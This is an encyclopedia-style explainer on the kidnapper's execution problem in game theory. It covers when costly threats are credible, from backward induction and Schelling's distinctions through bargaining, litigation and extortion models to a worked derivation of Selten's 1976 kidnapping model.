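# The kidnapper's execution problem: when is a threat credible if carrying it out costs the threatener?

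## What is the kidnapper's execution problem?

The kidnapper's execution problem is a puzzle in game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. A kidnapper threatens to kill a hostage unless the family pays a ransom. If the family refuses, he can no longer get the money, and killing the hostage would bring him a heavier sentence if the police catch him. If he cares only about money and punishment, he will let the hostage go. If both sides can follow this reasoning, the family has no reason to believe the threat and the kidnapper has no reason to expect a ransom.

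"Execution" means carrying out the threat, which for a kidnapper is killing the hostage. The same problem affects any threat that would hurt the threatener to carry out, such as a union's threat of a long strike over a few cents or a government's threat of nuclear war over a border incident. The kidnapping version became known through the German economist Reinhard Selten, who in 1976 published a model in which the chance of an irrational killing makes the threat effective again. Since real families do pay ransoms, the simple argument that such threats aren't credible must fail at least some of the time.

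### The argument as a game

In this example, the kidnapper first demands a ransom of 500, in thousands of dollars. The family then pays or refuses. If it pays, the kidnapper releases the hostage and the game ends. This assumes that he keeps his word once he has the money, which is a separate problem. If the family refuses, the kidnapper makes the third and last move by either killing the hostage or releasing him. A payoff is a number, measured here in money, that represents how good an outcome is for a player.

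| Outcome | Kidnapper | Family |
|---|---|---|
| The family pays | 500 | −500 |
| The family refuses, the kidnapper releases | 0 | 0 |
| The family refuses, the kidnapper kills | −50 | −1,200 |

The 1,200 is the family's loss if the hostage dies, and the 50 is the kidnapper's extra expected punishment for murder.

A strategy is a plan that specifies what a player will do at every point where he might have to choose, even at points that play never reaches. Once the kidnapper has made his demand, he has two strategies, "kill if refused" and "release if refused". The family also has two, "pay" and "refuse". A Nash equilibrium, named after the American mathematician John Nash, is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only his own.

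This game has a Nash equilibrium in which the threat works: the family plays "pay" and the kidnapper plays "kill if refused". Given the kidnapper's plan, the family loses 500 by paying and 1,200 by refusing, so it pays. If the family pays, the kidnapper never has to act on his plan, so he collects 500 under either plan and cannot gain by switching. He does not need to plan on killing for certain. The family will pay as long as it expects death to follow a refusal with probability at least 500/1,200, or 5/12, and each such probability gives another Nash equilibrium.

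If the family refused, the kidnapper would release the hostage, because releasing gives him 0 and killing gives him −50. This last decision is a subgame, which is a part of the game that starts at a point where the player about to move knows everything that has happened, and that contains everything that can follow. A subgame-perfect equilibrium is a set of strategies in which every player's choice is best from each point of the game onward, including points that play never reaches. "Pay; kill if refused" is not subgame-perfect, because killing is not the kidnapper's best choice at his last move. The same is true of every version in which he kills with positive probability.

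Backward induction is the usual way to find a subgame-perfect equilibrium. One starts with the last decision, works out what that player would choose, and then moves back a step, treating that choice as settled. The kidnapper would release the hostage if the family refused to pay, so the family is choosing between losing 500 and losing nothing, and it refuses. "Refuse; release if refused" is the only subgame-perfect equilibrium, and in it the kidnapper earns nothing.

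Political scientists use the same method on international crises. Slantchev (2014), in *National Security Strategy*, works through a game in which a challenger may escalate, the defender may then resist or give in, and a challenger who meets resistance must attack or back down. A challenger who backs down loses 10. In a war, a weak challenger loses 12 and a tough one loses only 1. The two versions of the game have the same three Nash equilibria (leaving aside strategies that involve chance), even though the weak challenger would back down at the last step and the tough one would fight. Backward induction gives a different outcome for each version. The defender resists a weak challenger, who therefore does better not to escalate. She gives in to a tough one, because she would lose 15 in a war and only 10 by giving in.

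A credible threat is one that the threatener would choose to carry out if the moment came. With the payoffs above, the kidnapper's threat is not credible. This argument makes strong assumptions: that the family knows those payoffs, that the kidnapper acts only on them, and that nobody's later dealings depend on what he does now.

### Threats, warnings and promises

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), a book on bargaining and deterrence, the American economist Thomas Schelling defined a threat as an announcement that the speaker will harm someone unless they comply, when the speaker would rather not do the harm once they have refused. If the speaker would want to do it anyway, Schelling proposed calling the announcement a warning, though ordinary speech calls both threats. A householder who tells a trespasser that he will call the police is giving a warning, because he would want to call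 them if the trespasser refused to leave. If he says that he will shoot, he is probably making a threat.

By this standard, some textbook kidnappers only warn. *Introduction to Game Theory*, a set of course slides, includes a kidnapping game in which the kidnapper prefers to kill if the ransom is not paid. Backward induction leads the family to pay, and the slides rightly describe the threat as credible. But it is credible simply because the kidnapper prefers to carry it out, so nothing is left to explain. Changing the kidnapper's payoff for killing to +50 in the three-move game above would have the same effect.

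A warning can still fail because the listener may not believe it. A kidnapper who would be better off with the hostage dead has to convince the family of that, but one who would not be better off has every reason to claim the same, so the family can't tell the two apart by what they say.

The definitions of "threat" and "credible threat" seem to exclude each other, because a threat is something the speaker would rather not carry out, while a credible threat is something he would choose to carry out. An announcement can meet both definitions only if something changes the kidnapper's choice before he has to make it. One such thing is a commitment, a step taken beforehand that removes or penalises the option of not carrying out the threat. Announcing the threat is not a commitment, at least in the three-move game, where talk changes neither the available moves nor the payoffs.

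Like a threat, a promise concerns something the speaker may later be tempted not to do, but the listener wants him to do it. The speaker has to act against his own interest when a threat fails or when a promise succeeds. Schelling tried defining a promise as a commitment that the other side can enforce or waive, but saw that the definition fails in some cases. He concluded that "threat" and "promise" are probably best taken as names for different aspects of the same tactic. Who can waive a commitment still matters for the kidnapper. A family that had refused to pay would gladly release him from his threat, so he gains nothing by binding himself to the family alone and needs a commitment that his victims cannot undo.

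The kidnapper needs a promise to spare the hostage if the family pays, as well as a threat to kill if it refuses. If the family thinks the hostage will die either way, it expects to lose 1,700 by paying and 1,200 by refusing, so even a credible threat earns the kidnapper nothing. Schelling similarly argued that the threat of relentless pursuit will not make spies surrender unless they can also count on immunity if they do.

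### What it means for a threat to be costly

The kidnapper's cost of execution is how much worse off he is if he kills the hostage than if he doesn't, once the family has refused to pay. In the example, this cost is 50. It excludes the ransom, which he has already lost by then, and the money he spent on the kidnapping, which he cannot recover either way.

The family's suffering does not enter the comparison. Schelling argued that all that matters for each player is the order in which that player ranks the outcomes. He was disagreeing with the game theorists Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa, who took roughly the view that a threat has force when it would hurt the victim more than the person making it. Their 1957 textbook characterised threats by the phrase "This will hurt you more than it hurts me." In the kidnapping game, even if killing cost the kidnapper 5,000 and the family only 501, the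 family would still pay if it were sure that he would kill, and he still would not kill.

A cost of 1 would spoil the threat as completely as a cost of 5,000, which is a reason to be a little wary of the argument. Many people would give up a small sum to get back at someone who had defied them, and if revenge is worth 51 to this kidnapper, his threat becomes a warning and the family should pay. The conclusion is much safer when killing would cost the kidnapper a great deal.

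Before the family has answered, a kidnapper who could bind himself to kill, and prove it to them, would collect 500 and never have to bear the 50. According to Schelling, the more certain it generally is that a threatener will act if defied, the less likely he is to have to. So the kidnapper would like to bind himself in advance to an act that he would want to avoid when the time came. Once the threat has failed, it no longer serves a purpose, and he and the family both have an interest in finding a way out of it.

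### From Nash to Selten

Game theorists knew about this difficulty before they had a way to handle it. In *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, Nash (1953) extended his earlier theory of bargaining to situations in which the parties can threaten each other. He remarked that a threat between rational people means little unless something compels the threatener to carry it out when the other side does not comply, and he assumed that the threatener would be compelled.

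Putting the kidnapper into Nash's model shows how much depends on that assumption. Abreu and Pearce (2007), in *Bargaining, Reputation, and Equilibrium Selection in Repeated Games with Contracts*, summarise the model as a game in two stages. First each side chooses a threat, and together the threats fix what everyone gets if there is no deal. Then the sides settle on Nash's bargaining solution, the agreement that maximises the product of their gains over having no deal. If the kidnapper's threat is to kill, no deal means −50 for him and −1,200 for the family. With a ransom of R, he gains R + 50 and the family gains 1,200 − R. The product (R + 50)(1,200 − R) is largest at R = 575, where each side gains 625. If his threat is only to release the hostage, no deal means 0 for both and the ransom is 0.

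The same kidnapper, with the same costs, gets 575 in Nash's model and nothing in the three-move game. The two models set the ransom differently, but the main difference is the kidnapper's last decision. A threat made in the first stage of Nash's model takes effect automatically if talks fail, while in the three-move game the kidnapper has to decide again whether to carry it out, and he decides not to.

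Abreu and Pearce (2015) argue in *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats* that enforcing threats is much less of a problem when the parties deal with each other repeatedly and can sign binding contracts. In their 2007 model of such dealings, a party can inflict the harm period by period while waiting for the other to concede. This model suits a trade dispute better than a kidnapping, because a killing happens once and destroys what the two sides were bargaining over.

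Nash's assumption matched common practice at the time. Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, recounts that most game theorists of the 1950s worked on cooperative games, which concern what groups of players can secure by acting together. Even those who studied individual strategies usually followed the mathematician John von Neumann in reducing a game to a single stage, at which all players choose their complete plans at once. This turns the kidnapping into a table with two rows and two columns, in which "pay; kill if refused" looks as sound as "refuse; release if refused". But the threat is empty because of the order of moves, which the table omits.

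In his book on commitment, Schelling asked how a person can bind himself to an act that he will not want to perform, and answered with many devices and examples. He thought it remarkable that people and nations have no simple, universal way of making such commitments. Schelling's threatener demands one particular outcome, like a kidnapper with a fixed price, whereas Nash's demands only that the other side agree to something and uses the threat to improve his position in the bargaining that follows.

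The book had no general test for telling empty threats from real ones. Selten provided one, and Myerson traces a fairly direct line from Schelling to him. At the end of a 1964 paper on cooperative games, Selten noted that Schelling had raised important questions about how people commit themselves to threats and promises, and that the cooperative approach had assumed those questions away. He made a similar remark in his 1965 paper, which was published in German in two parts. That paper dealt with firms competing in a market where customers respond slowly to prices, and Selten required the firms' strategies to form an equilibrium in every subgame.

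The test also applies to business threats. Econlib gives the example of an established firm that threatens a price war against any newcomer. A newcomer stays out if it believes the threat, but enters if it realizes that a price war would cost the established firm more than it was worth. Both outcomes are Nash equilibria, but only the one in which the newcomer enters is subgame-perfect.

In 1975 Selten made the idea stricter by supposing that any player may, with some tiny probability, make any move by mistake. This also rules out the equilibrium in which the family pays and the kidnapper plans to kill if refused. If there is even a one-in-a-million chance that the family refuses by accident, the kidnapper is no longer indifferent between planning to kill and planning to release, because the kidnapper expects to do worse by planning to kill. Selten used these mistakes to test equilibria, and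 let their probability shrink to zero. In the kidnapping model he published the following year, he allowed one specific departure from rationality, in which the kidnapper kills the hostage after a low offer, and made it likely enough for the family to fear.

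## Does a longer negotiation, or harm done in stages, make the threat credible?

In the three-move game, the family answers only once, but real negotiations can go on for weeks. Someone who punishes an early refusal may get more later, although a kidnapper with one hostage can carry out his threat only once.

Shavell and Spier (2002), in *Threats Without Binding Commitment*, studied threats of this kind in a game that can last many periods. In each period the victim pays some amount, possibly zero, and the threatener then either carries out the threat or waits for the next period. Carrying out the threat ends the game, because he cannot do the same harm twice. He cannot bind himself to act after a refusal or to hold back after a payment.

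### Why more time does not help

Suppose, as before, that killing leaves the kidnapper 50 worse off. At any point he could decide never to kill, and from then on he would get whatever the family chose to pay, which is never less than zero. If he kills, he gets −50 and the game ends, so no later payment can make up for the loss. In a subgame-perfect equilibrium he therefore never kills, whatever has happened so far. The family can work out that the hostage will live whether it pays or not, so it pays nothing.

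This proof does not need a last period, so it covers negotiations with or without a fixed end. Schwarz and Sonin (2004), in *A Theory of Brinkmanship, Conflicts, and Commitments*, extended the result to players who dislike risk and to payments that flow continuously.

The length of the game does matter if killing the hostage would benefit the kidnapper. Suppose it would leave him 50 better off, and both sides know that the game ends after ten weeks. In the tenth week he kills the hostage however much the family has just paid, because no more money can come, so the family pays nothing that week. In the ninth week, waiting would only get him the same 50 a week later, so he kills the hostage that week instead. The same reasoning applies to every earlier week, so he kills the hostage in the first. The family believes his threat to kill if it refuses, but it pays nothing because it expects him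 to kill even if it pays.

If the negotiation has no fixed end, the family can keep him waiting by paying a little at a time. Let δ, the discount factor, be the value today of one dollar received next week, and suppose it is 0.9 for both sides. If the family pays p every week, a kidnapper who has just collected a payment values the future ones at δp/(1 − δ), or 9p. He prefers waiting to killing if 9p is at least 50, so p must be at least about 5.6. Paying forever costs the family p/(1 − δ), or 10p. If it refuses and he kills, it loses 1,200, so it will pay up to 120 a week. Any weekly payment between these limits can be part of a subgame-perfect equilibrium in which he kills if the family ever misses a payment, because he then expects no more money. In another equilibrium, the family never pays and he kills at once.

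The lecture slides *Schelling on bargaining* put the lower limit at (1 − δ) times the kidnapper's gain from killing, which would be 5 here. That is slightly too low if he decides after each payment, because he keeps the money he has just received whether or not he kills.

Shavell and Spier cite the Vikings as an example of extortion through repeated payments, and Schwarz and Sonin add that some medieval cities paid stronger neighbours every year for peace. A blackmailer can also demand more money after the victim has paid, since he still knows the secret. Leppamaki (2025) models a blackmailer who cannot commit not to demand more, and finds conditions under which he can still extort money.

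Even a threatener who would gain by acting may not get much more than that gain from the threat. In Schwarz and Sonin's model, a victim making a continuous payment can reduce it gradually. After each small cut, the aggressor does better to wait than to attack, until the payment falls to the level at which attacking is just as good. In equilibrium the victim pays only that much, and the aggressor ends up no better off than if he had attacked at the start.

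### Haggling and the outside option

The victim in Shavell and Spier's game decides how much to pay, but the two sides do not make offers and counter-offers. The standard model of haggling is Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 alternating-offers game. *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*, a survey by Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989), describes it. One side proposes a division, the other accepts or refuses, and whoever refuses makes the next proposal. Each round of delay makes a deal worth less to both sides.

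Suppose the family values the hostage's safe return at 1,200 and considers endless captivity as bad as his death, while the kidnapper loses nothing but time by holding him. Let s be the proposer's share of the 1,200, and let δ be the discount factor for a week's delay. The other side could refuse and make its own proposal a week later, which is worth δs to it now, so the proposer must offer exactly that. This gives 1 − s = δs, so s = 1/(1 + δ). With δ at 0.9, the kidnapper gets about 632 if he makes the first demand and about 568 if the family makes the first offer.

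Binmore, Avner Shaked and John Sutton added an outside option, which a bargainer can take by refusing an offer and leaving the talks. They found that an option worth less than what he would get by staying changes nothing, because the other side knows he won't use it. If it is worth more, he gets exactly its value. A kidnapper who could somehow earn 700 by killing would get 700 from a family that made the first offer. If killing is worth −50 to him, he gets 568, the same as if he couldn't kill.

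So the kidnapper can get a ransom in this model, but the threat to kill adds nothing to it. The family pays because each week of captivity harms it a little more and only he can release the hostage. How much it pays depends on which side loses less by waiting. In a version where each side loses a fixed sum per week, a kidnapper who makes the first demand gets the whole 1,200 if a week costs him 20 and the family 60. If the costs are reversed, he gets only 20.

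Nash's model gave this kidnapper a ransom of 575 because it assumed that the hostage is killed automatically if there is no deal. The outside-option principle implies that this assumption is wrong when the kidnapper would have to choose to kill. But if each refusal carries a small risk that the talks collapse and the hostage dies without any decision by the kidnapper, and delay itself matters little, the haggling does lead to a ransom close to 575. *An Outside Option Experiment* (Binmore, Shaked and Sutton, 1989) tested the principle against the older practice of treating outside options as the no-deal payoffs, and found that the principle predicted bargains well.

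However, the result depends on the bargaining rules. Shaked found that if a player can leave just after the other side refuses, as he can by hanging up the telephone, there are several equilibria, and in some of them "this is my final offer" is a credible threat. That does not help a kidnapper who would lose by killing, since he can always do better by staying on the line. Binmore and colleagues were more worried that John Harsanyi and Selten had used a somewhat different bargaining model and reached very different conclusions about outside options.

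### Dividing the threat

If one large threat is hard to believe, a threatener might break it into small ones. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, recommended this where the harm is a matter of degree. A country that receives aid may not believe a donor's threat to end all of it over some misused funds, because that would hurt both countries badly. A threat to cut aid a little for each small misuse is easier to believe, and if the recipient doubts it at first, the donor can make a few cuts to show it is serious without doing much damage.

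A kidnapper with three hostages can't teach the same lesson by killing one of them. Suppose he demands 500 for each hostage, and each killing costs him 50. If killing the first made the families pay for the other two, he would spend 50 to earn 1,000. But once only one hostage is left, he is back in the three-move game, where he won't kill the hostage and nobody will pay. When two are left, killing one would be worthwhile only if it brought in money for the other, and it can't, because nobody will pay for the last hostage whatever he has done before. The same reasoning then rules out the first killing. With a hundred hostages the argument takes more steps but ends the same way. Schwarz and Sonin note that a blackmailer who can do harm only a fixed number of times, at a cost to himself each time, earns nothing.

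Schelling's lesson fails here because the families already know exactly how much worse off a killing would leave the kidnapper, and they know that he knows it, so they have nothing to learn. If they were unsure whether he minded killing, a first killing could change their minds about whether he would kill again, which is how reputation works. Making the steps smaller does not help by itself. Ten threats that would each leave him 5 worse off are no more credible than one that would leave him 50 worse off, if he gains nothing by carrying out any of them.

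### When there is no last step

The argument about the three hostages started from the last hostage, but harm that can go on indefinitely has no last stage to start from. Suppose a gang demands 40 a week from a shopkeeper. Whenever he refuses, the gang can break his windows, which costs him 60 and costs the gang 5 in risk and trouble. Let δ again be 0.9.

In one subgame-perfect equilibrium, the shopkeeper pays every week. If he ever refuses, the gang breaks his windows and he goes back to paying. If the gang ever fails to punish a refusal, he never pays again. The gang therefore carries out the threat after a refusal, spending 5 to protect future payments worth 360. The shopkeeper pays because he would rather lose 40 than 60. In another equilibrium, he never pays and the gang never breaks a window, because doing so would cost it 5 and bring in nothing. Both equilibria are possible with the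 same costs and perfectly informed players, so the gang can't use the theory to work out which one it is in. If everyone knew which week would be the last, only the second would remain subgame-perfect.

Strikes are the best-known threat of this kind, since a strike costs the workers their wages and the union can decide every week whether to continue. In *Striking for a Bargain between Two Completely Informed Agents*, Fernandez and Glazer (1991) modelled such a wage negotiation between a union and a firm. They found equilibria in which the union strikes for several periods before the two sides agree, although both are rational and know everything about each other. This is possible because the game has some equilibria with low wages and others with high wages. If giving up the strike early would lead to a low-wage equilibrium, and settling early would lead to a high-wage one, the union and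 the firm may both prefer to lose a few weeks of pay and output. Fernandez and Glazer thought that the same could happen in tariff wars, debt negotiations and wars in general.

A kidnapper who can kill a hostage only once can still risk the hostage's life every week. Schwarz and Sonin call this brinkmanship, in which the threatener takes a visible step that may or may not end in disaster. Suppose a kidnapper demands 30 a week to leave a hostage unharmed, and after each missed payment he does something that has a 5 percent chance of killing the hostage. The hostage's death would cost him 50, so each risk costs him 2.5 on average. The 95 percent chance that the hostage survives and the payments resume is worth about 257 to him, so he is willing to take the risk. The family does better by paying. Paying forever costs it 300 in today's money, while missing one payment and then resuming costs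 it about 317, including the 5 percent chance of the hostage's death, which the family counts as a loss of 1,200.

Shavell and Spier's proof does not apply to this threat, because the game usually continues after the harmful step and the extortionist still has something to gain. But the threat's credibility depends on there being no known last week, and this game too has an equilibrium in which the family never pays and he never takes the risk. The steady payments also fit a protection racket or blackmail better than an ordinary kidnapping, in which the family pays once to get the hostage back.

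Schwarz and Sonin's example is the Chevalier d'Eon, a French diplomat in London who held secret letters about Louis XV's plans to invade Britain. When his superior ordered him home, he demanded money and permission to stay in England, and threatened to reveal the letters. Publishing them could have made him hated in both France and Britain, and the French court did not take him seriously. He then published a pamphlet with a few fragments and vague hints. Every hint increased the risk that the English would go looking for the rest. France let him stay and paid him an allowance. The story fits the model, but the pamphlet may also have worked by convincing the king that d'Eon was reckless enough to publish everything. In the model, the victim has no such doubts about the threatener.

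### When the last step pays

A threat can also work in stages, even with a fixed end, if the final stage is worth reaching. Lawsuits often have this structure. Suppose a plaintiff expects a court to award him 100, but a trial would cost each side 140. As the economist Rasmusen explains of such nuisance suits, the plaintiff will give up if the defendant refuses to settle, however much the trial would have cost the defendant. Like the kidnapper, the plaintiff would be worse off if he carried out his threat.

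In *A New Theory Concerning the Credibility and Success of Threats to Sue*, Bebchuk (1996) pointed out that litigants spend this money over time. Suppose each side spends its 140 in two stages of 70. If the case reaches the second stage, the plaintiff can't recover his first 70, but he can spend another 70 to win 100, so he will go on. At that point he would accept any settlement above 30, and the defendant would pay anything up to 170. If they split the difference, they settle for 100.

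At the start, the plaintiff's threat to sue is credible too, because by spending 70 he can reach a settlement of 100. He would again accept anything above 30, the defendant would again pay up to 170, and they settle for 100 before either has spent anything. The plaintiff collects the full value of a judgment that would have cost him 140 to win. *The Unexpected Value of Litigation* (Grundfest and Huang, 2006) uses the same method and extends it to cases where the parties learn something between the stages. A suit can then gain value because the plaintiff can drop it if the news is bad.

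The threat's credibility depends on how the costs are split between stages. If the plaintiff had to spend 30 first and 110 later, he would give up at the second stage, and the defendant would pay nothing. In *On Divisibility and Credibility*, another 1996 paper, Bebchuk found that dividing the costs more finely may help the plaintiff and can never hurt him.

The threat's credibility also depends on the plaintiff's bargaining power. In the example, he gets half of what both sides save by settling, which covers the 70 he spends on the first stage. If the defendant could always hold him to the least he would accept, the second-stage settlement would be only 30. He would not spend 70 to get 30, and splitting the costs into more stages would not make his threat to sue credible.

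The plaintiff's last step is worthwhile because a court will order the defendant to pay him. A kidnapper who kills gets no such payment. If he divided the killing into ten steps that cost him 5 each, the tenth would still bring him a dead hostage and no money, so he would not take it. The earlier steps would therefore not frighten anyone who had thought this through.

Nor can the kidnapper serve part of a murder sentence in advance, and the extra punishment for murder is his main reason not to kill the hostage. By contrast, Rasmusen notes that a company with lawyers on a fixed salary can credibly threaten to sue, because it has already paid for much of the work. Even if the law already punished kidnapping as heavily as murder, the kidnapper would only be indifferent between killing the hostage and sparing him.

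*Negative Expected-Value Suits* (Bebchuk and Klement 2009) lists other reasons why a plaintiff can win a settlement even when a trial would be expected to cost him more than it brings in, including private information, a reputation for going to trial and a retainer agreement with a lawyer. A kidnapper may have substitutes for some of these, but he has none for the court's award unless he gains from the death itself, as he may when the hostage could identify him. In that case he doesn't need to split the threat into stages, but he has to convince the family that he won't kill the hostage after it has paid.

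## How does Selten's model make the threat work?

*Simple Game Model of Kidnapping* (Selten, 1976) makes the threat credible by assuming that a kidnapper who gets a low offer may kill the hostage even though this leaves him worse off. The family has to take this "non-rational execution" into account even if it knows that killing the hostage is against his interests.

Cartwright, Hernandez-Castro and Cartwright (2019), who apply the model to ransomware in *To pay or not*, report that Selten attributed the killing to "irrational aggression". Selten had already concluded in *The Chain Store Paradox* (1974) that explaining strategic behaviour seems to require a theory of limited rationality. His kidnapping model limits rationality only by allowing for the kidnapper's aggression. Otherwise, the kidnapper and the family calculate perfectly, and each knows that the other does.

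### The moves and the payoffs

*Kidnapping model* (Iqbal, Masson and Abbott, 2017) sets out Selten's game in full before changing its assumption that a killing does not affect the chance of capture.

1. The kidnapper decides whether to kidnap anyone. If he decides not to, the game ends.
2. If he goes ahead, he takes the hostage to a hidden place and demands a ransom D.
3. The family offers an amount C, which can be anything from zero to D.
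4. With probability α, the kidnapper kills the hostage non-rationally.
5. If he has not done so, he makes a rational choice between releasing the hostage for C and killing the hostage.
6. The police catch him with probability q, whether he has killed or not.

The probability of non-rational execution is

α = a(1 − C/D),

where a is a number between 0 and 1. If the family offers nothing, α equals a. If it offers the full demand, α is zero. In between, the risk falls in a straight line as the offer covers more of the demand. With a at 0.5, an offer of half the demand carries a 25 percent risk of death. Only the proportion matters, so an offer of 250 is much more dangerous when the kidnapper has asked for 1,000 than when he has asked for 500.

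The family makes just one offer, and the kidnapper can't answer it with a lower demand. Iqbal and colleagues regard this as a simple description of a longer negotiation.

| Outcome | Kidnapper | Family |
|---|---|---|
| No kidnapping | 0 | 0 |
| He releases the hostage for C and escapes | C | −C |
| He releases the hostage and the police catch him | −X | 0 |
| He kills the hostage and escapes | −Y | −W |
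| He kills the hostage and the police catch him | −Z | −W |

W is the family's loss if the hostage dies, measured in money. X, Y and Z are the kidnapper's losses in the three bad outcomes. All are positive, and Z is at least as large as X because the courts do not punish a kidnapper less for having killed. Y could stand for remorse, or for the trouble of living as a wanted murderer.

If the police catch the kidnapper after a release, they recover the ransom and return it, so the family loses nothing. This assumption affects the size of the ransom. The kidnapper collects nothing if he kills the hostage, so he can't take the money and then kill.

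The model leaves out what the kidnapper spends on preparing the crime, the strain of the negotiation on the family, and any satisfaction they might get from seeing him caught. It also leaves out time, so the family pays only because the hostage might die. In a haggling model like Rubinstein's, they would pay to end the captivity sooner.

For example, suppose W is still 1,200, X is 1,000, Y is 25 and Z is 1,150, all in thousands of dollars, while q is 0.2 and a is 0.5.

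### The kidnapper's rational choice

The last decision that anyone makes is the kidnapper's choice between releasing and killing in step 5. If he releases the hostage, he expects

(1 − q)C − qX.

If he kills, he expects

−(1 − q)Y − qZ.

Releasing the hostage leaves the kidnapper better off than killing by (1 − q)(C + Y) + q(Z − X). The first term is positive and the second is never negative, so he always prefers to release the hostage, even if the family has offered nothing. In the example, if the family offers nothing, he gets −200 if he releases the hostage and −250 if he kills. Killing leaves him 50 worse off, as it did in the three-move game.

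Selten's kidnapper never kills by choice, and his threat still isn't credible. But his choice is no longer the only thing that determines whether the hostage lives. The killing in step 4 is formally a chance event rather than a player's decision, and its probability is one of the rules of the game, so backward induction can't eliminate it.

### What the family offers

The family knows that the kidnapper will accept any offer if he doesn't lose his temper first. It therefore has to choose between a higher payment and a higher risk. Its expected loss is

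(1 − α)(1 − q)C + αW.

The first term is the ransom, which the family loses only if the hostage survives and the kidnapper escapes. The second is the loss if the kidnapper kills the hostage.

Suppose the family considers adding one more dollar to its offer. The extra dollar costs (1 − α)(1 − q) on average. It also lowers the probability of a killing by a/D, and each unit of probability is worth W − (1 − q)C to the family, the difference between losing the hostage and paying for a release. As the offer rises, the cost of another dollar goes up, because the hostage is more likely to survive and the family is more likely to have to pay. The benefit goes down, because there is less difference left between the two outcomes. The best offer is the one at which they are equal:

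(1 − α)(1 − q) = (a/D)[W − (1 − q)C].

Putting in α = a(1 − C/D) and solving for C gives

C = W/(2(1 − q)) − (1 − a)D/(2a).

This formula can produce an amount above D or below zero, and the family can't gain from either. Paying the full demand already removes the risk, so there is no reason to offer more. The formula gives exactly D when the demand is

D1 = [a/(1 + a)] · W/(1 − q),

and it gives exactly zero when the demand is

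D2 = [a/(1 − a)] · W/(1 − q).

The family therefore pays in full if the demand D is at most D1. If D is between D1 and D2, it makes the partial offer given by the formula. If D is above D2, it offers nothing and takes the risk.

In the example, W/(1 − q) is 1,500, so D1 is 500 and D2 is 1,500. When the kidnapper demands 500, the family is only just willing to pay all of it. If the family held back one unit, it would save 0.8 on average, because it had a 20 percent chance of recovering the money anyway. But the risk of a killing would rise by 0.1 percentage points. A killing would leave the family 800 worse off than paying, so the added risk means an average loss of 0.8, equal to the saving.

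If the kidnapper demands 1,000, the family offers 750 − 500 = 250, and the hostage then dies with probability 0.5 × (1 − 250/1,000), or 37.5 percent. This is the family's best offer if it values the hostage's life at 1,200. Its expected loss is 575 if it offers 250, compared with 600 if it offers either nothing or 500, and 800 if it pays in full.

A bigger demand makes the family offer less because α depends on C/D. Each extra unit the family offers lowers the risk by 0.1 percentage points when the demand is 500, but by only 0.05 points when it is 1,000, so the family gets less safety for its money.

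### The best demand

The kidnapper can work all of this out before he names his price. Up to D1, the family pays whatever he asks and nobody dies, so he gains by asking for more. Beyond D1, asking for more reduces the offer and at the same time makes a killing more likely. With the family's best offer, the risk is

α = (1 + a)/2 − aW/(2(1 − q)D),

which climbs from zero at D1 to a at D2. Both effects hurt the kidnapper, since he would rather receive more money and would rather not kill. Past D2, the offer is zero and the risk stays at a, so his expected payoff stops changing.

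| Demand | Offer | Risk of death | Family's expected loss | Kidnapper's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 250 | 0% | 200 | 0 |
| 500 | 500 | 0% | 400 | 200 |
| 750 | 375 | 25% | 525 | 12.5 |
| 1,000 | 250 | 37.5% | 575 | −93.75 |
| 1,500 | 0 | 50% | 600 | −225 |

The best demand is therefore D1, which is 500 in the example. A kidnapper who asks for 750, hoping for a bit more, gets almost nothing on average. His temper endangers him as well as the hostage, because if he kills the hostage he gets no ransom and has an expected payoff of −250. The risk that he will lose his temper helps him only if his demand is low enough that the family never takes that risk.

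### Whether to kidnap at all

Going back to the first move, a kidnapper who demands D1 and gets it expects

(1 − q)D1 − qX = aW/(1 + a) − qX.

The kidnapper goes ahead if his expected gain, aW/(1 + a) − qX, is positive. In the example, aW/(1 + a) is 400 and q is 0.2, so he gains from kidnapping only if X is below 2,000. If X is 1,000, he expects to gain 200.

In the subgame-perfect equilibrium, the kidnapper takes a hostage and demands D1 if the condition holds, and the family pays in full. The kidnapper then releases the hostage, as he would have done after any other offer unless he had lost his temper. The equilibrium is unique except when aW/(1 + a) equals qX, in which case he is indifferent between kidnapping and not kidnapping.

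In this equilibrium, the kidnapper demands the highest ransom the family will pay in full, so the family doesn't bargain and the hostage isn't killed. The family pays because the hostage might otherwise be killed, and the probability of that falls to zero once it has paid. The model therefore can't explain a hostage's death without some mistake or missing information, for instance if the kidnapper overestimates W and demands too much.

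Cartwright and colleagues argue that criminals are likely to stumble towards the best demand, even if they never calculate it, because those who come closer to it make more money. This is persuasive for ransomware gangs, which can try different prices on thousands of victims, but much less so for someone who kidnaps one person in his life.

### How much irrationality the threat needs

If a is zero, the kidnapper never loses his temper, so the family offers nothing, no matter how much he demands. The three-move game gives the same result. Selten's model adds that a rational kidnapper would foresee this and not kidnap anyone, because he would risk prison for no money.

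A small a helps the kidnapper little. In the example, his best demand is about 15 when a is 0.01 and about 136 when a is 0.1, both too low to make up for an expected punishment of 200. With X at 1,000, kidnapping is worthwhile only when a is above 0.2, at which point the ransom is 250. The original argument against the threat is therefore stronger than it might look, because a family that sees only a small chance of an irrational killing will pay too little to make the crime worth committing.

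The ransom shrinks to zero as *a* does, so non-rational execution can't be one of the vanishingly rare mistakes that Selten had used a year earlier to test equilibria.

A more irrational kidnapper always gets a larger ransom, but only up to a limit. As a approaches 1, a/(1 + a) approaches one half, so even a kidnapper who is almost certain to kill if offered nothing gets no more than W/(2(1 − q)), or 750 in the example. This is half of what the hostage's safe return is worth to the family, allowing for the chance of recovering the money.

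The family's ability to offer slightly less than the demand keeps the ransom down. If it could only pay in full or offer nothing, it would pay as long as (1 − q)D was no more than aW, so the kidnapper could get up to 750 with a at 0.5. But when the demand is 750, a family that can make a partial offer does better by offering 375, which reduces its expected loss from 600 to 525. To stop the family from offering less than he demands, the kidnapper has to lower his demand to 500.

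In the three-move game, a family facing a demand of 500 paid if it put the probability of death after a refusal at 5/12 or more. A 20 percent chance of getting the money back would lower that threshold to 1/3. In Selten's game, where the family can also haggle, it pays the full 500 only if a is at least 1/2.

Cartwright and colleagues describe irrational aggression as a way for the criminal to commit himself to rejecting low counter-offers. They add that a criminal who allows no counter-offers is like one with a high a, and that he will get close to everything the victim would pay if the police are unlikely to catch him. The comparison is slightly off, because when q is close to zero, a high a brings the ransom in Selten's model to only about half of W. The criminal needs both a high a and a rule against counter-offers to get close to the whole of W.

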